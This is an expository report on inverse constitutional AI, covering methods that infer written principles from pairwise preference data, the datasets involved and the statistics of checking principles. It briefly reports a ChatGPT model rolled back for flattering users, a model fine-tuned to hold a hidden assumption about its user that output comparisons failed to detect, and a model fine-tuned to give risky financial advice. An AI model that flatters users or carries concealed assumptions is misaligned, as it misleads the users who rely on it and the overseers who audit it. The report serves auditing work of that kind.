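# Inferring Written Principles from Preference Data: Inverse Constitutional AI and Related Methods

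## Preference data and the problem of inferring a constitution from it

Inverse constitutional AI is the task of inferring written rules from people's choices. The choices come from a preference dataset, which contains thousands of records in which someone saw two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. The rules, called principles, are single sentences such as "select the more polite response", and a short list of them is a constitution. AI companies use preference datasets to train chatbots and researchers use them to rank chatbots, but most records contain only the choices, without the reasons for them. Since 2024, several research groups have published methods for inferring principles from these datasets.

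The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows the difficulty. It is a single record from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people in many countries. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator (the person or AI whose choice became the label) preferred GPT-4's answer.

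The most obvious reason to prefer GPT-4's answer is that Ramaphosa is the right name, but the answer is also longer, more formal and more hedged. "Select the factually correct response", "select the longer response" and "select the response that admits its limits" all pick the same winner, so the label doesn't distinguish between them. If the same annotator preferred a short correct answer to a long wrong one in a second pair, that would be evidence against the length rule. Any evidence about annotators' reasons therefore has to come from patterns across many pairs.

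People's stated priorities are a limited guide to the preferences they express in ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares participants' stated priorities for AI responses with the ratings they later gave. The questionnaire omitted length, formatting and refusal wording, but these features tracked the ratings at least as closely as text proxies for the attributes it included.

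### How labels become scores

Developers rarely read the labels one by one. They fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people are likelier to prefer. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is the logistic function of the difference:

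$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. As Liu and colleagues describe, engineers often start from a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

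The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. The score also comes without an explanation. In the simplest version, it is a weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes from the text, and fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' numbers. LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, computes 4,096 of these numbers, and none of them has a name. Some methods for inferring principles keep this regression but replace these numbers with a few dozen that people can interpret.

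The same formula can rank chatbots, with each score assigned to a whole model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. The paper fits one Bradley-Terry coefficient per model, and the gap between two coefficients gives the chance that one model beats the other. The site earlier used Elo ratings, a system from chess that puts the same curve on a different scale, where one point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

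A ranking of this kind shows that a model wins but not why. That gap has had practical consequences. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) cite the ChatGPT model that OpenAI rolled back because it flattered users, and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick whose wordy, emoji-heavy answers on Chatbot Arena raised concerns. They argue that better tools for measuring such traits could make similar drifts easier to see.

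### Constitutional AI and its inverse

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, made the related objection that RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and that nobody can summarise what so many labels add up to. They instead wrote the goals down as roughly ten plain-language principles and used these to train a harmless assistant in two stages. In the first stage, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer against a principle, rewrote it, and repeated the process with another principle drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of responses, and an AI judge (a language model that chooses the better of two responses) picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI labels, then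 ran reinforcement learning as usual. They still used human labels for helpfulness, but none for harmlessness. They say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

Constitutional AI runs from principles to labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned it round and stated the inverse as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\max_{c} \; \{\, \text{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c)) \;\; \text{s.t.} \;\; |c| \le n \,\}$$

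Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels on a set of preference pairs, and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that a language model $M$ gives the same pairs when it judges by the constitution $c$. The constitution may have at most $n$ principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

The limit $n$ is there to force compression. Without it, a constitution could reproduce all the labels by listing the winner of every pair, and readers would learn nothing from it. For individual users, Findeis and colleagues lowered the limit to three principles.

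A constitution's accuracy in the formula depends on the model $M$ that applies it, and that model has leanings from its own training. On ordinary data, a default judge (an AI judge with no constitution) already agrees with people much of the time, so the principles may contribute little to high agreement. The formula also does not include people's reasons for their choices. It measures only how well a list of principles predicts the labels, and quite different lists can predict them equally well.

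Timothy Kostolansky's MIT thesis of May 2024 also introduced a problem called inverse constitutional AI at about the same time. As Findeis and colleagues point out, his version goes from preferences to principles but doesn't test whether a model can reconstruct the labels from those principles. That test makes the problem measurable, so this report uses the formula above as its definition.

### Propose, score, combine

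The methods differ a great deal in their machinery, but the work always falls into the same three steps.

Candidate principles come from a proposer, usually a language model that reads preference pairs and suggests rules that would explain the choices. Given the South African pair, it might return the three rules about correctness, length and admitting limits.

Next, a scoring model checks each candidate principle against every pair in the dataset. It labels which response fits the principle better, or marks the principle as not applicable. For example, "Select the response that refuses to answer" does not apply to the South African pair, since neither model refused. The labels for the whole dataset are used to calculate the principle's coverage (the share of pairs to which it applies) and how often its pick matches the annotator's on those pairs.

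Principles that each do well alone will still conflict. "Select the more concise response" favours the two-word answer about Zuma, while "select the factually correct response" favours the other. The executor resolves such conflicts and turns the list of principles into one choice per pair. In Findeis and colleagues' algorithm, the executor is a language model with the constitution in its prompt. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a logistic regression with one weight for each feature, meaning a measurable property on which the two responses differ. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of original labels that the executor reproduces. It is most informative on pairs that were not used to find the principles.

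One language model can fill all three roles, as GPT-4o did in several of the original ICAI experiments. Distinguishing the roles is still useful because low reconstruction accuracy does not show which one failed. The proposer may have missed the rule that mattered. If it found the rule, the scoring model may have misread "more polite" as "longer", or the executor may have ignored the rule because its training favors the opposite.

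### The datasets

Six datasets come up again and again in this work, and they differ in ways that affect what anyone can extract from them.

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") is a dataset from Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, the workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so anyone training a harmless model should treat the other reply as the preferred one. The core dataset has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers largely left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuition. Researchers and workers agreed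 on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 pairs, although the researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one. If a constitution reproduces 65% of the labels in a dataset like this, a careful human outsider might therefore do no better.

AlpacaEval is small by comparison: 648 pairs, with four annotators judging each, which allows a majority vote.

Chatbot Arena, the website described earlier, is now called LMArena. Visitors type any prompt they like, see two answers, and vote for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad" before learning the models' names. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total above 3 million. Research on extracting principles mostly uses published samples of tens of thousands of votes.

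People's choices between two responses seem to be steadier over time than their verdicts on whether either is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for anyone inferring principles from pairwise choices, but only indirectly, because voters' reasons for choosing a model could change even if its share of the votes does not.

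*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes PRISM's participants as 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US. The preference data cover about 8,000 conversations, many on contested topics, with 21 models. Participants also wrote in their own words how an AI should behave, so PRISM contains both their stated wishes and their actual choices.

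In MultiPref, two human experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the data, which makes it the natural place to compare kinds of annotator.

Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instruction as PRISM, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment had a single model write four per prompt, instructing it to express diverse values. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing.

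That difference in sampling strongly affects which preferences can be inferred from the data. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's response pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all, whereas Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. They distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which the two responses vary, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict the label. If both responses in every pair are equally secular, collecting more labels won't show whether annotators prefer secular answers. An inferred constitution can therefore omit a value that is important to the annotators because they never had the chance to choose on it.

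### What the principles are for

Whether a constitution is any good depends on the job, and the jobs pull in different directions.

When a developer audits a dataset before training on it, the descriptions have to be true of the data. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the audit has worked. A rule that covers two pairs in a hundred adds almost nothing to reconstruction accuracy, but if the rule is "prefer the response that helps with a dangerous request", it may be the one thing the developer needed to know. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature from the labels even if that feature did not cause anyone's choice, so an auditor has reason to worry about a bad correlation even when no annotator had it in mind.

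Accurate descriptions matter much less when a constitution is used to label new data. Findeis and colleagues inferred constitutions from 100 labelled pairs and used them to label 1,000 more, where the goal is to match the labels people would have chosen. A principle that misdescribes what the model responds to does little harm there, as long as the new pairs resemble the old ones.

A summary of the dataset trades accuracy for brevity, because a few sentences will not capture every consideration behind thousands of choices. Findeis and colleagues concede that an opaque reward model may be the better tool when only accuracy matters.

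Comparisons between groups of annotators, such as experts and crowdworkers or humans and an AI judge, should score both groups the same way. Errors in the scoring model do less damage if they affect both groups equally. Equal effects are harder to assume when one annotator is a language model, because it may share the scoring model's blind spots.

Inferring a constitution for a single person is hard because there is little data. The two Chatbot Arena users whom Findeis and colleagues studied had left 9 and 12 labels. From about that many labels, a personal constitution has to predict its owner's preferences better than it predicts another user's. The owner should also be able to read it and delete individual principles. Readable features also allow a system to adapt selectively. In Movva and colleagues' example, it could learn that a user wants paragraphs instead of bullet points without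 also learning to echo the user's politics.

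## Describing the difference between two sets of texts

The method of proposing rules and then checking them predates the work on preferences. It comes from the more general task of finding a sentence that is true more often of texts in one set than in another. For example, the sets might be last year's tweets and this year's, and the sentence might be "is optimistic about the pandemic". Statisticians already had tests for whether two datasets differ, but Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue in *What is different between these datasets?* that people need to know how they differ before they can do much about it. Preference data fit the task if all the preferred responses go in one set and all the rejected ones in the other, though this discards the record of which responses were compared with each other.

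### Propose, check, re-rank

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, turned the task into a search for the sentence with the best score. Take one text at random from each pile and ask people which of the two fits the sentence $s$ better. The score is how often they pick the text from the target pile:

$$\mathrm{CA}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1 \sim D_1,\; x_0 \sim D_0}\,[\,h_s(x_1, x_0)\,]$$

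Here $D_1$ is the target set, $D_0$ is the other set, and $h_s(x_1, x_0)$ is 1 if people consider $x_1$ "more $s$" than $x_0$. A sentence $s$ that separates the sets perfectly scores 100%, and a useless one scores about 50%.

There are too many possible sentences to test them all, so a proposer generates a small set of candidates. The proposer was GPT-3, whose prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Each prompt contained five texts from each pile, followed by the phrase "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1" for GPT-3 to complete. Five random texts may not show the difference, especially if the piles overlap, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which pile a text came from and drew many of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently. They also cut off each completion at the first comma or full stop, because GPT-3 tended to add a second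 claim about the other group, which would have needed its own check. Thirty prompts with two completions each gave 60 candidates.

Because human judgments are expensive, UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, scored the candidates instead. It checked each candidate on 400 random pairs, with one text from each set. For each pair, it answered whether text A was, for example, more positive than text B, then answered again with the texts swapped so that a bias toward "yes" would cancel out. The five highest-scoring candidates became the output.

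Neither model was built for this job, so the researchers also made training data. They collected 302 hypotheses, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't fit.

The evaluation used 54 real classification datasets whose positive class already had a description written by a person. The evaluators compared each system's top five descriptions with the human one and kept the closest match, without knowing which system had produced which description. An example of a match rated "close" in the table is "is about sports team" where the person had written "is about sports".

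| System | Same meaning | Close | Share of the 54 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 175B proposer, fine-tuned, with scoring model | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| 13B proposer, fine-tuned, with scoring model | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| 13B proposer, not fine-tuned, with scoring model | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| 13B proposer, not fine-tuned, no scoring model | 4 | 0 | 7% |

A proposer that could only repeat the 302 training hypotheses matched 10 tasks, so the fine-tuned models had learned to do more than repeat that list. These are GPT-3 models from 2020, and the percentages are out of date. Later systems mostly prompt a general-purpose model without special training, but they still check hypotheses against a larger set of texts. That check alone raised the number of tasks the small model matched from 4 to 17.

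Some of the system's descriptions were correct even though they didn't match the human ones. Several papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" class as plot summaries, and the researchers confirmed in the original paper that the sentences had been collected that way. On a spam dataset, the system described spam as having more hyperlinks. The researchers then ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a classifier trained on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam with the links and none without them, which shows that the method can find unintended patterns that models learn.

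### Adding a goal

Two sets of texts usually differ in many ways, and the most obvious difference may not interest the user. For example, "achieves higher scores" perfectly separates high-scoring essays from low-scoring ones, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know how the writing styles differ. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore had the user write a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and included it in the proposer's prompt along with the samples.

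They judged each description on two counts. Validity is the difference between the piles in how well the description fits single texts:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

$T(h,x)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how certain three crowdworkers are on average that description $h$ is true of text $x$. If a description clearly fits 40% of set A and 25% of set B, its validity is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Relevance is rated 2, 1 or 0. For the goal of studying writing style, "write in first person" gets a 2, "use the word 'I'" gets a 1 because it only hints at a style, and "argue for abortion" gets a 0.

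The researchers built 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each one, the two piles of texts differed in a way that mattered for the goal and in a more obvious way that didn't. For example, the goal might be to compare topics when one pile held English texts, mostly about sports, and the other held French texts, mostly about art. With both the goal and a scoring model, GPT-4 gave the right answer 27% of the time. The rate fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the scoring model and 5% without either. The researchers counted only the single top description and accepted it only if it was equivalent to the known answer.

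They also gathered 675 real problems, with texts ranging from airline reviews to presidential speeches. On a sample of these problems, raters gave the top relevance score to 79% of the hypotheses that an older GPT-3 model proposed when it was given the goal, and to 52% of those it proposed without the goal.

With preference data, the goal is normally to explain why people chose as they did. This goal keeps the proposer from suggesting trivial differences, but it may also bias the proposer toward respectable reasons, such as accuracy, over ones like length.

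### Traits that separate two models

Comparing chatbots brought this work closer to preference data, because two models can answer the same prompt, producing paired texts. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) looked for "vibes", or traits that distinguish two models. Each vibe is a scale with two described ends, such as formal and friendly.

VibeCheck gives GPT-4o five prompts at a time, with both models' answers, and has it list traits on which the answers differ. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, then score each pair on each trait: 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are level or the trait doesn't apply. Each judge sees each pair in both orders, and a score that changes with the order counts as 0. VibeCheck drops traits on which the judges barely agree and traits that barely separate the models. It then looks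 for new traits in the pairs where the remaining traits predict the wrong model, usually for three rounds.

Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on Chatbot Arena votes between Llama-3-70B and two stronger rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to see why users liked Llama so much. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to prefer answers with those traits. The discovered traits predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time and the user's vote 61% of the time. With a generic list of ten traits from GPT-4o, the figures were 72% and 61%. Deriving traits from the data therefore helped to tell the models apart but hardly helped to predict votes. This is less surprising given that VibeCheck filters and ranks traits by how well they separate the models, and assumes that users care about them.

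Dunlap and colleagues also acknowledge the causal problem. An answer may seem more engaging because it is accurate and clear, in which case "engaging" predicts the votes even though it isn't what people voted for. The proposer also misses some differences. In an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5's answers with human ones, 200 annotators noticed that GPT sometimes makes up facts. VibeCheck recovered most of the annotators' observations, but not that one.

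More recent work describes how versions of a model differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared how often machine-learned features appear in each set of texts. It reported bigger differences than language-model proposers found, at a half to an eighth of the cost. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) then improved the language-model approach. In its version, a model lists the differences within each pair of answers, and a clustering step groups the ones that recur. This version and the feature-based approach were about equally accurate.

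Kempf and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Comparing outputs can only reveal what the prompts elicit, and the model never stated this assumption in response to the 1,000 ordinary prompts they used, so neither approach found it.

### What two piles lose

Suppose a preference dataset has 100 pairs, and numbered lists appear in 62 of the preferred responses and 48 of the rejected ones. Lists are then 14 percentage points more common in the preferred set. How well a list predicts people's choices also depends on how often both responses in a pair have one, and that information is lost when the pairs are separated into two sets.

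| | Both have a list in 40 pairs | Both have a list in 10 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the preferred response has one | 22 | 52 |
| Only the rejected response has one | 8 | 38 |
| Neither has one | 30 | 0 |
| The response with the list wins | 22 of 30 (73%) | 52 of 90 (58%) |

With 40 shared lists, the trait seldom distinguishes the responses but is a fairly good guide when it does. With 10, it distinguishes nearly every pair and is only a little better than a coin toss. The gap is 14 points either way, because

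$$\text{difference between piles} = \text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

where coverage is the share of pairs in which only one response has the trait, and accuracy is how often that response wins. Drawing random pairs from the two piles, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2022, doesn't help. Among random pairs in which only one response has a list, it would be the preferred one about 64% of the time in both datasets, which is wrong for both.

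The evidence is also stronger for the 22–8 split than for the 52–38 split. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.05 for both, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about one time in twenty if lists made no difference. A test that keeps the pairs together gives about 0.02 for the 22–8 split, which is reasonably solid, and 0.17 for the 52–38 split, which could easily be luck.

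Kempf and colleagues report coverage and accuracy separately for this reason. One of their models was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" identified it with 100% accuracy but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Ranking by the difference between piles would place that description below a trait that applies to every prompt and identifies the correct model 52% of the time.

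Separating the responses into a preferred set and a rejected set also makes the proposer's task harder. If it compares a preferred answer about tax law with a rejected birthday poem, most of the differences will come from the prompts. Comparing responses within a pair avoids this problem because both answer the same prompt.

Comparing texts in pairs can still miss a trait that wins on some prompts and loses on others. In VibeCheck's data, humour was associated with winning on writing prompts and with losing on science and coding prompts. If the funnier response won 70% of the writing pairs and 30% of an equal number of coding pairs, it would win 50% overall, and humour would look irrelevant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) offers two remedies, both of which need the researcher to name the groups in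 advance, such as writing and coding prompts.

One remedy gives each feature a separate weight in each group. In tests on summaries of US bills with planted differences, it was the only method that recovered differences whose direction reversed between groups. The other remedy subtracts each group's average and gives small groups more weight, and is meant for differences that keep their direction but occur in a rare group. When the relevant topics were rare, its descriptions scored 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to the true differences, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary pooled method. A preference pair can be treated as the smallest possible group. Subtracting its average leaves only the difference between the two responses, which the regression behind a reward model also uses.

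### Sample sizes, held-out checks and many hypotheses

How many texts the proposer should read at once is partly a matter of taste. VibeCheck uses five pairs per prompt, and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) typically uses 20. A larger batch makes common patterns easier to see but rare ones easier to miss. Kempf and colleagues' method, like the original ICAI algorithm, uses one pair at a time, which catches rare differences but produces many accidental ones that a later step has to merge or discard.

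The number of pairs used for checking matters more. A win rate measured on 400 pairs has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the principle applies to only a tenth of those pairs, 40 are left and the margin grows to about 15 points, so a principle with a measured win rate of 60% could easily have a true rate of 50%.

Descriptions should also be checked on texts the proposer hasn't read, since a description based on a handful of texts will tend to fit those texts. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues set aside half of each set of texts for this check. On the half used for discovery, their scoring model gave "mentions lack of legroom" a validity of 0.38 for reviews of a budget airline against those of its parent company. Crowdworkers reading the other half gave it 0.16. The human figure was lower for all five discoveries that the paper discusses in detail. Both the judge and the texts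 had changed, so it's hard to know how much of the drop comes from overfitting and how much from the scoring model's mistakes. Where a dataset has several responses to one prompt, Pope and colleagues keep them all on the same side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would make the check too easy.

Testing many hypotheses creates another problem. If someone tests 60 worthless principles at the usual 5% threshold, about three will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 95%. The common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

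$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keep the first $k$ hypotheses. Under standard assumptions, the expected share of false discoveries among those kept is then at most $q$. With 135 hypotheses and $q = 0.05$, a lone survivor needs a p-value below about 0.0004, while if 108 survive the cut-off rises to 0.04. Zhong and colleagues set $q$ at 10% and kept 13 of 21 discoveries, but they had picked those 21 by hand from 3,296, partly because they looked likely to pass. The result is no guide to how many of the rest are true.

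Pope and colleagues compared models before and after some change, using 135 groups of prompts about personality and values and testing one hypothesis per group. A hypothesis passed if a second model could use it to tell which version had written an unseen response. About 108 hypotheses passed when the change was training on another model's reasoning. None passed after an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, although a 5% threshold without the correction would have let through about seven by chance. That attempt did have side effects on a different set of prompts, which asked the model to complete facts about people and things. About 10 of 50 hypotheses passed on those prompts, and the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate answers.

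A hypothesis can pass such a test without being true in every part. Pope and colleagues found that their validated hypotheses often combine several differences. One is that a model tends to make narrative asides and sweeping or contradictory claims, and occasionally endorses something problematic. Any one of these traits might be enough to tell the models apart, and the test can't show which. To use such a hypothesis as a rule for choosing between responses, one would have to split it up and check each part separately.

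## Proposing principles with a language model

A description such as "uses more numbered lists" becomes a principle when someone rewrites it as an instruction for choosing between two responses. Findeis and colleagues' ICAI algorithm avoids this step by prompting the proposer to write such instructions directly, one preference pair at a time. Several later methods modify this algorithm or use it as a baseline.

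### The five steps

In the first step, the proposer by default runs twice on each labelled pair, with differently worded prompts, and generates several principles per run. A few hundred pairs can therefore produce more than a thousand candidates, many of them nearly identical.

The second step groups the near-copies. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that candidates with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The third step picks one principle at random from each group and discards the others.

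In the fourth step, the scoring model applies every remaining principle to every pair, which gives each principle a count of correct, incorrect and not-relevant votes. Findeis and colleagues once tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, which took 400,000 votes. To save money, they put one pair and several principles into each prompt and have the model answer for each principle separately. A model's first answer can influence its later ones, but the researchers expected this to matter less for comparisons than for numerical scores, and they found the votes reliable enough on their data.

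The fifth step filters the principles. It drops any that apply to less than 10% of the pairs or don't help reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

The researchers chose a constitution of n = 5 principles after a test on 30 artificial pairs, whose labels followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Accuracy rose from one principle to three and again from three to five, then levelled off. Three principles could in theory have been enough, but only if each matched a different rule.

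### The filter on 200 pairs

Suppose that the scoring model has voted on three principles across 200 pairs, with these results:

| Select the response that... | Correct | Incorrect | Coverage | Accuracy | Net votes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| uses a numbered list | 42 | 18 | 30% | 70% | +24 | ranked first |
| is longer | 85 | 65 | 75% | 57% | +20 | ranked second |
| declines to help with a crime | 12 | 0 | 6% | 100% | +12 | dropped |

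The length rule is wrong 65 times but ranks close behind the list rule because it applies to many more pairs. The rule about crime is never wrong, but the filter drops it because its coverage is below 10%, and it would have ranked last even without that threshold.

Net votes equal the number of pairs multiplied by coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1), the same expression that gave the difference between two piles of texts. The ranking therefore favours broad, weak rules over narrow, reliable ones in the same way. But the scoring model keeps the two responses in each pair together, so anyone can use the counts to calculate coverage and accuracy separately.

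The ranking also doesn't account for the strength of the evidence. If a coin toss decided whether each vote was correct, a split at least as uneven as 85–65 would occur about 12% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for 42–18 and 0.05% for 12–0. The filter has kept the principle with the weakest evidence and dropped the one with the strongest. The 12–0 record slightly overstates the evidence, because the algorithm tests principles on the same pairs it used to propose them, so one of the twelve correct votes probably comes from the pair that suggested the rule. Without that vote, the record would be 11–0, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

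Some minimum is still useful, though, because a rule that rarely applies can look accurate by chance. In the AlpacaEval data, "select the response that presents ambiguous or non-committal language" was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 0.2% of 648 pairs, or about one pair. On Chatbot Arena it applied to around 66 pairs and was right 30% of the time. A minimum number of votes would remove flukes like this one and could still keep the 12–0 rule. A fixed percentage also becomes less sensible as datasets grow, since a rule that covers 6% of 10,000 pairs has 600 votes. When Findeis and colleagues looked for biases, they picked principles by hand and deliberately considered some that rarely applied.

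The filter discards some informative rules because they usually disagree with the labels. A principle with 18 correct votes and 42 incorrect ones would, if reversed, predict the labels as well as the list rule does. "Select the response that is overly general and vague" agreed with only 26% to 30% of the labels it applied to on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so its opposite would probably do well. But the algorithm doesn't reverse principles, so the opposite rule can enter the constitution only if the proposer also suggests it.

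A vote is a coarse measurement too, because it records a near-tie and an obvious case in the same way. Findeis and colleagues describe a follow-up to Kostolansky's thesis in which Kostolansky and Julian Manyika instead measured how much a principle raises the probability that a language model assigns to the correct label. A rise from 55% to 60% would improve a principle's score, even though it wouldn't change the model's choice. But companies don't always let outsiders see these probabilities. The experiments used Llama-2-7b, a fairly weak open model, and the method also needs a starting constitution to improve on.

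### Which steps make a difference

Findeis and colleagues tested their algorithm by changing one part of it at a time on four small datasets. The first was the artificial one about cats, colours and ice cream. The labels in the second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, as language models already do. The third reversed those labels, and the fourth was AlpacaEval with its labels reversed. The figures are the percentage of labels that a model reproduced using the resulting constitution, averaged over six runs.

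| Version of the algorithm | Cats, colours, ice cream | Truthful, helpful, polite | The same, reversed | AlpacaEval, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full algorithm | 87 | 92 | 84 | 66 |
| One neutral prompt per pair | 82 | 89 | 63 | 66 |
| Five pairs per prompt | 83 | 98 | 69 | 72 |
| Near-copies left in | 80 | 94 | 84 | 70 |
| Random principles, no testing | 52 | 69 | 31 | 41 |

Skipping the tests was the only change that clearly did harm. Without them, the model scored below 50%, the score for random guessing, on the two reversed datasets. The other differences could easily be noise. For example, the score dropped from 84% to 63% with a single prompt, but the results of those six runs had a standard deviation of 31 points.

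So, on this evidence, the checking step matters more than the details of how the proposer generates candidate rules. But checking can only select from those candidates, and the wording of the prompt affects which ones the proposer generates.

### Wording the prompt

According to Findeis and colleagues, the prompt affects whether the principles are specific or general, and whether they name something to seek or avoid. GPT-3.5-Turbo had difficulty producing both positive and negative principles from one prompt, so the default uses two. For individual Chatbot Arena users, they changed the wording to get principles more specific to each person. For the long conversations in HH-RLHF, they told the model to concentrate on the last turn.

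The ICAI prompt includes the label, which can lead the model to justify whichever response won. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead prompts a model to imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between two items, and to list reasons for choosing each one. Each reason must express a single preference without mentioning the specific items. Because the model gives reasons for both choices, a rule and its opposite are more likely to both appear.

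Other versions of this prompt ask for reasons based on personal values, or for detailed sketches of the people who might hold each preference. The persona version rules out "This option is better" because that statement judges quality and doesn't describe a person. For the same pair of responses, the default prompt might yield "prefers short answers", while the persona prompt might yield a busy nurse who reads on her phone. Either could be true of an annotator, but only the first is easy to check against other pairs.

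If a model proposes principles without seeing the preference labels, a later step has to use them. Findeis and colleagues tested a baseline adapted from PopAlign, in which a model invents principles for each pair and immediately applies them, without seeing any labels. The baseline reproduced every label in the truthful, helpful and polite dataset and none in the reversed version, because its principles reflected the model's own preferences in both cases.

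### Too few groups, too many near-copies

The number of groups in the second step involves a trade-off. If it is too small, the method discards good rules before testing them, because it puts only one randomly chosen principle from each group to the vote. A group about length might contain "select the longer response", "select the more detailed response" and "select the shorter response", since annotators will have preferred the shorter response in some pairs. If the method picks "select the shorter response" and most annotators prefer longer answers, the filter drops that principle, and the final constitution doesn't mention length even though length predicts the labels.

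Using more groups loses fewer principles but lets more near-duplicates into the ranking. The ranking scores each principle separately, so "longer", "more detailed" and "more thorough" could fill three of the five places even though the second and third add almost nothing to the first. As an optional remedy, Findeis and colleagues take more top-ranked principles than they need, cluster them again, and keep the best one from each group.

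Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, instead build the list one principle at a time. At each step they add the principle that most improves the accuracy of a majority vote by the principles on the list. A near-copy of a listed principle corrects few of the list's mistakes, so it is much less likely to be chosen than a narrower rule that is right where the others are wrong. This addresses the duplication directly, whereas clustering relies on similar wording to identify rules that make similar choices.

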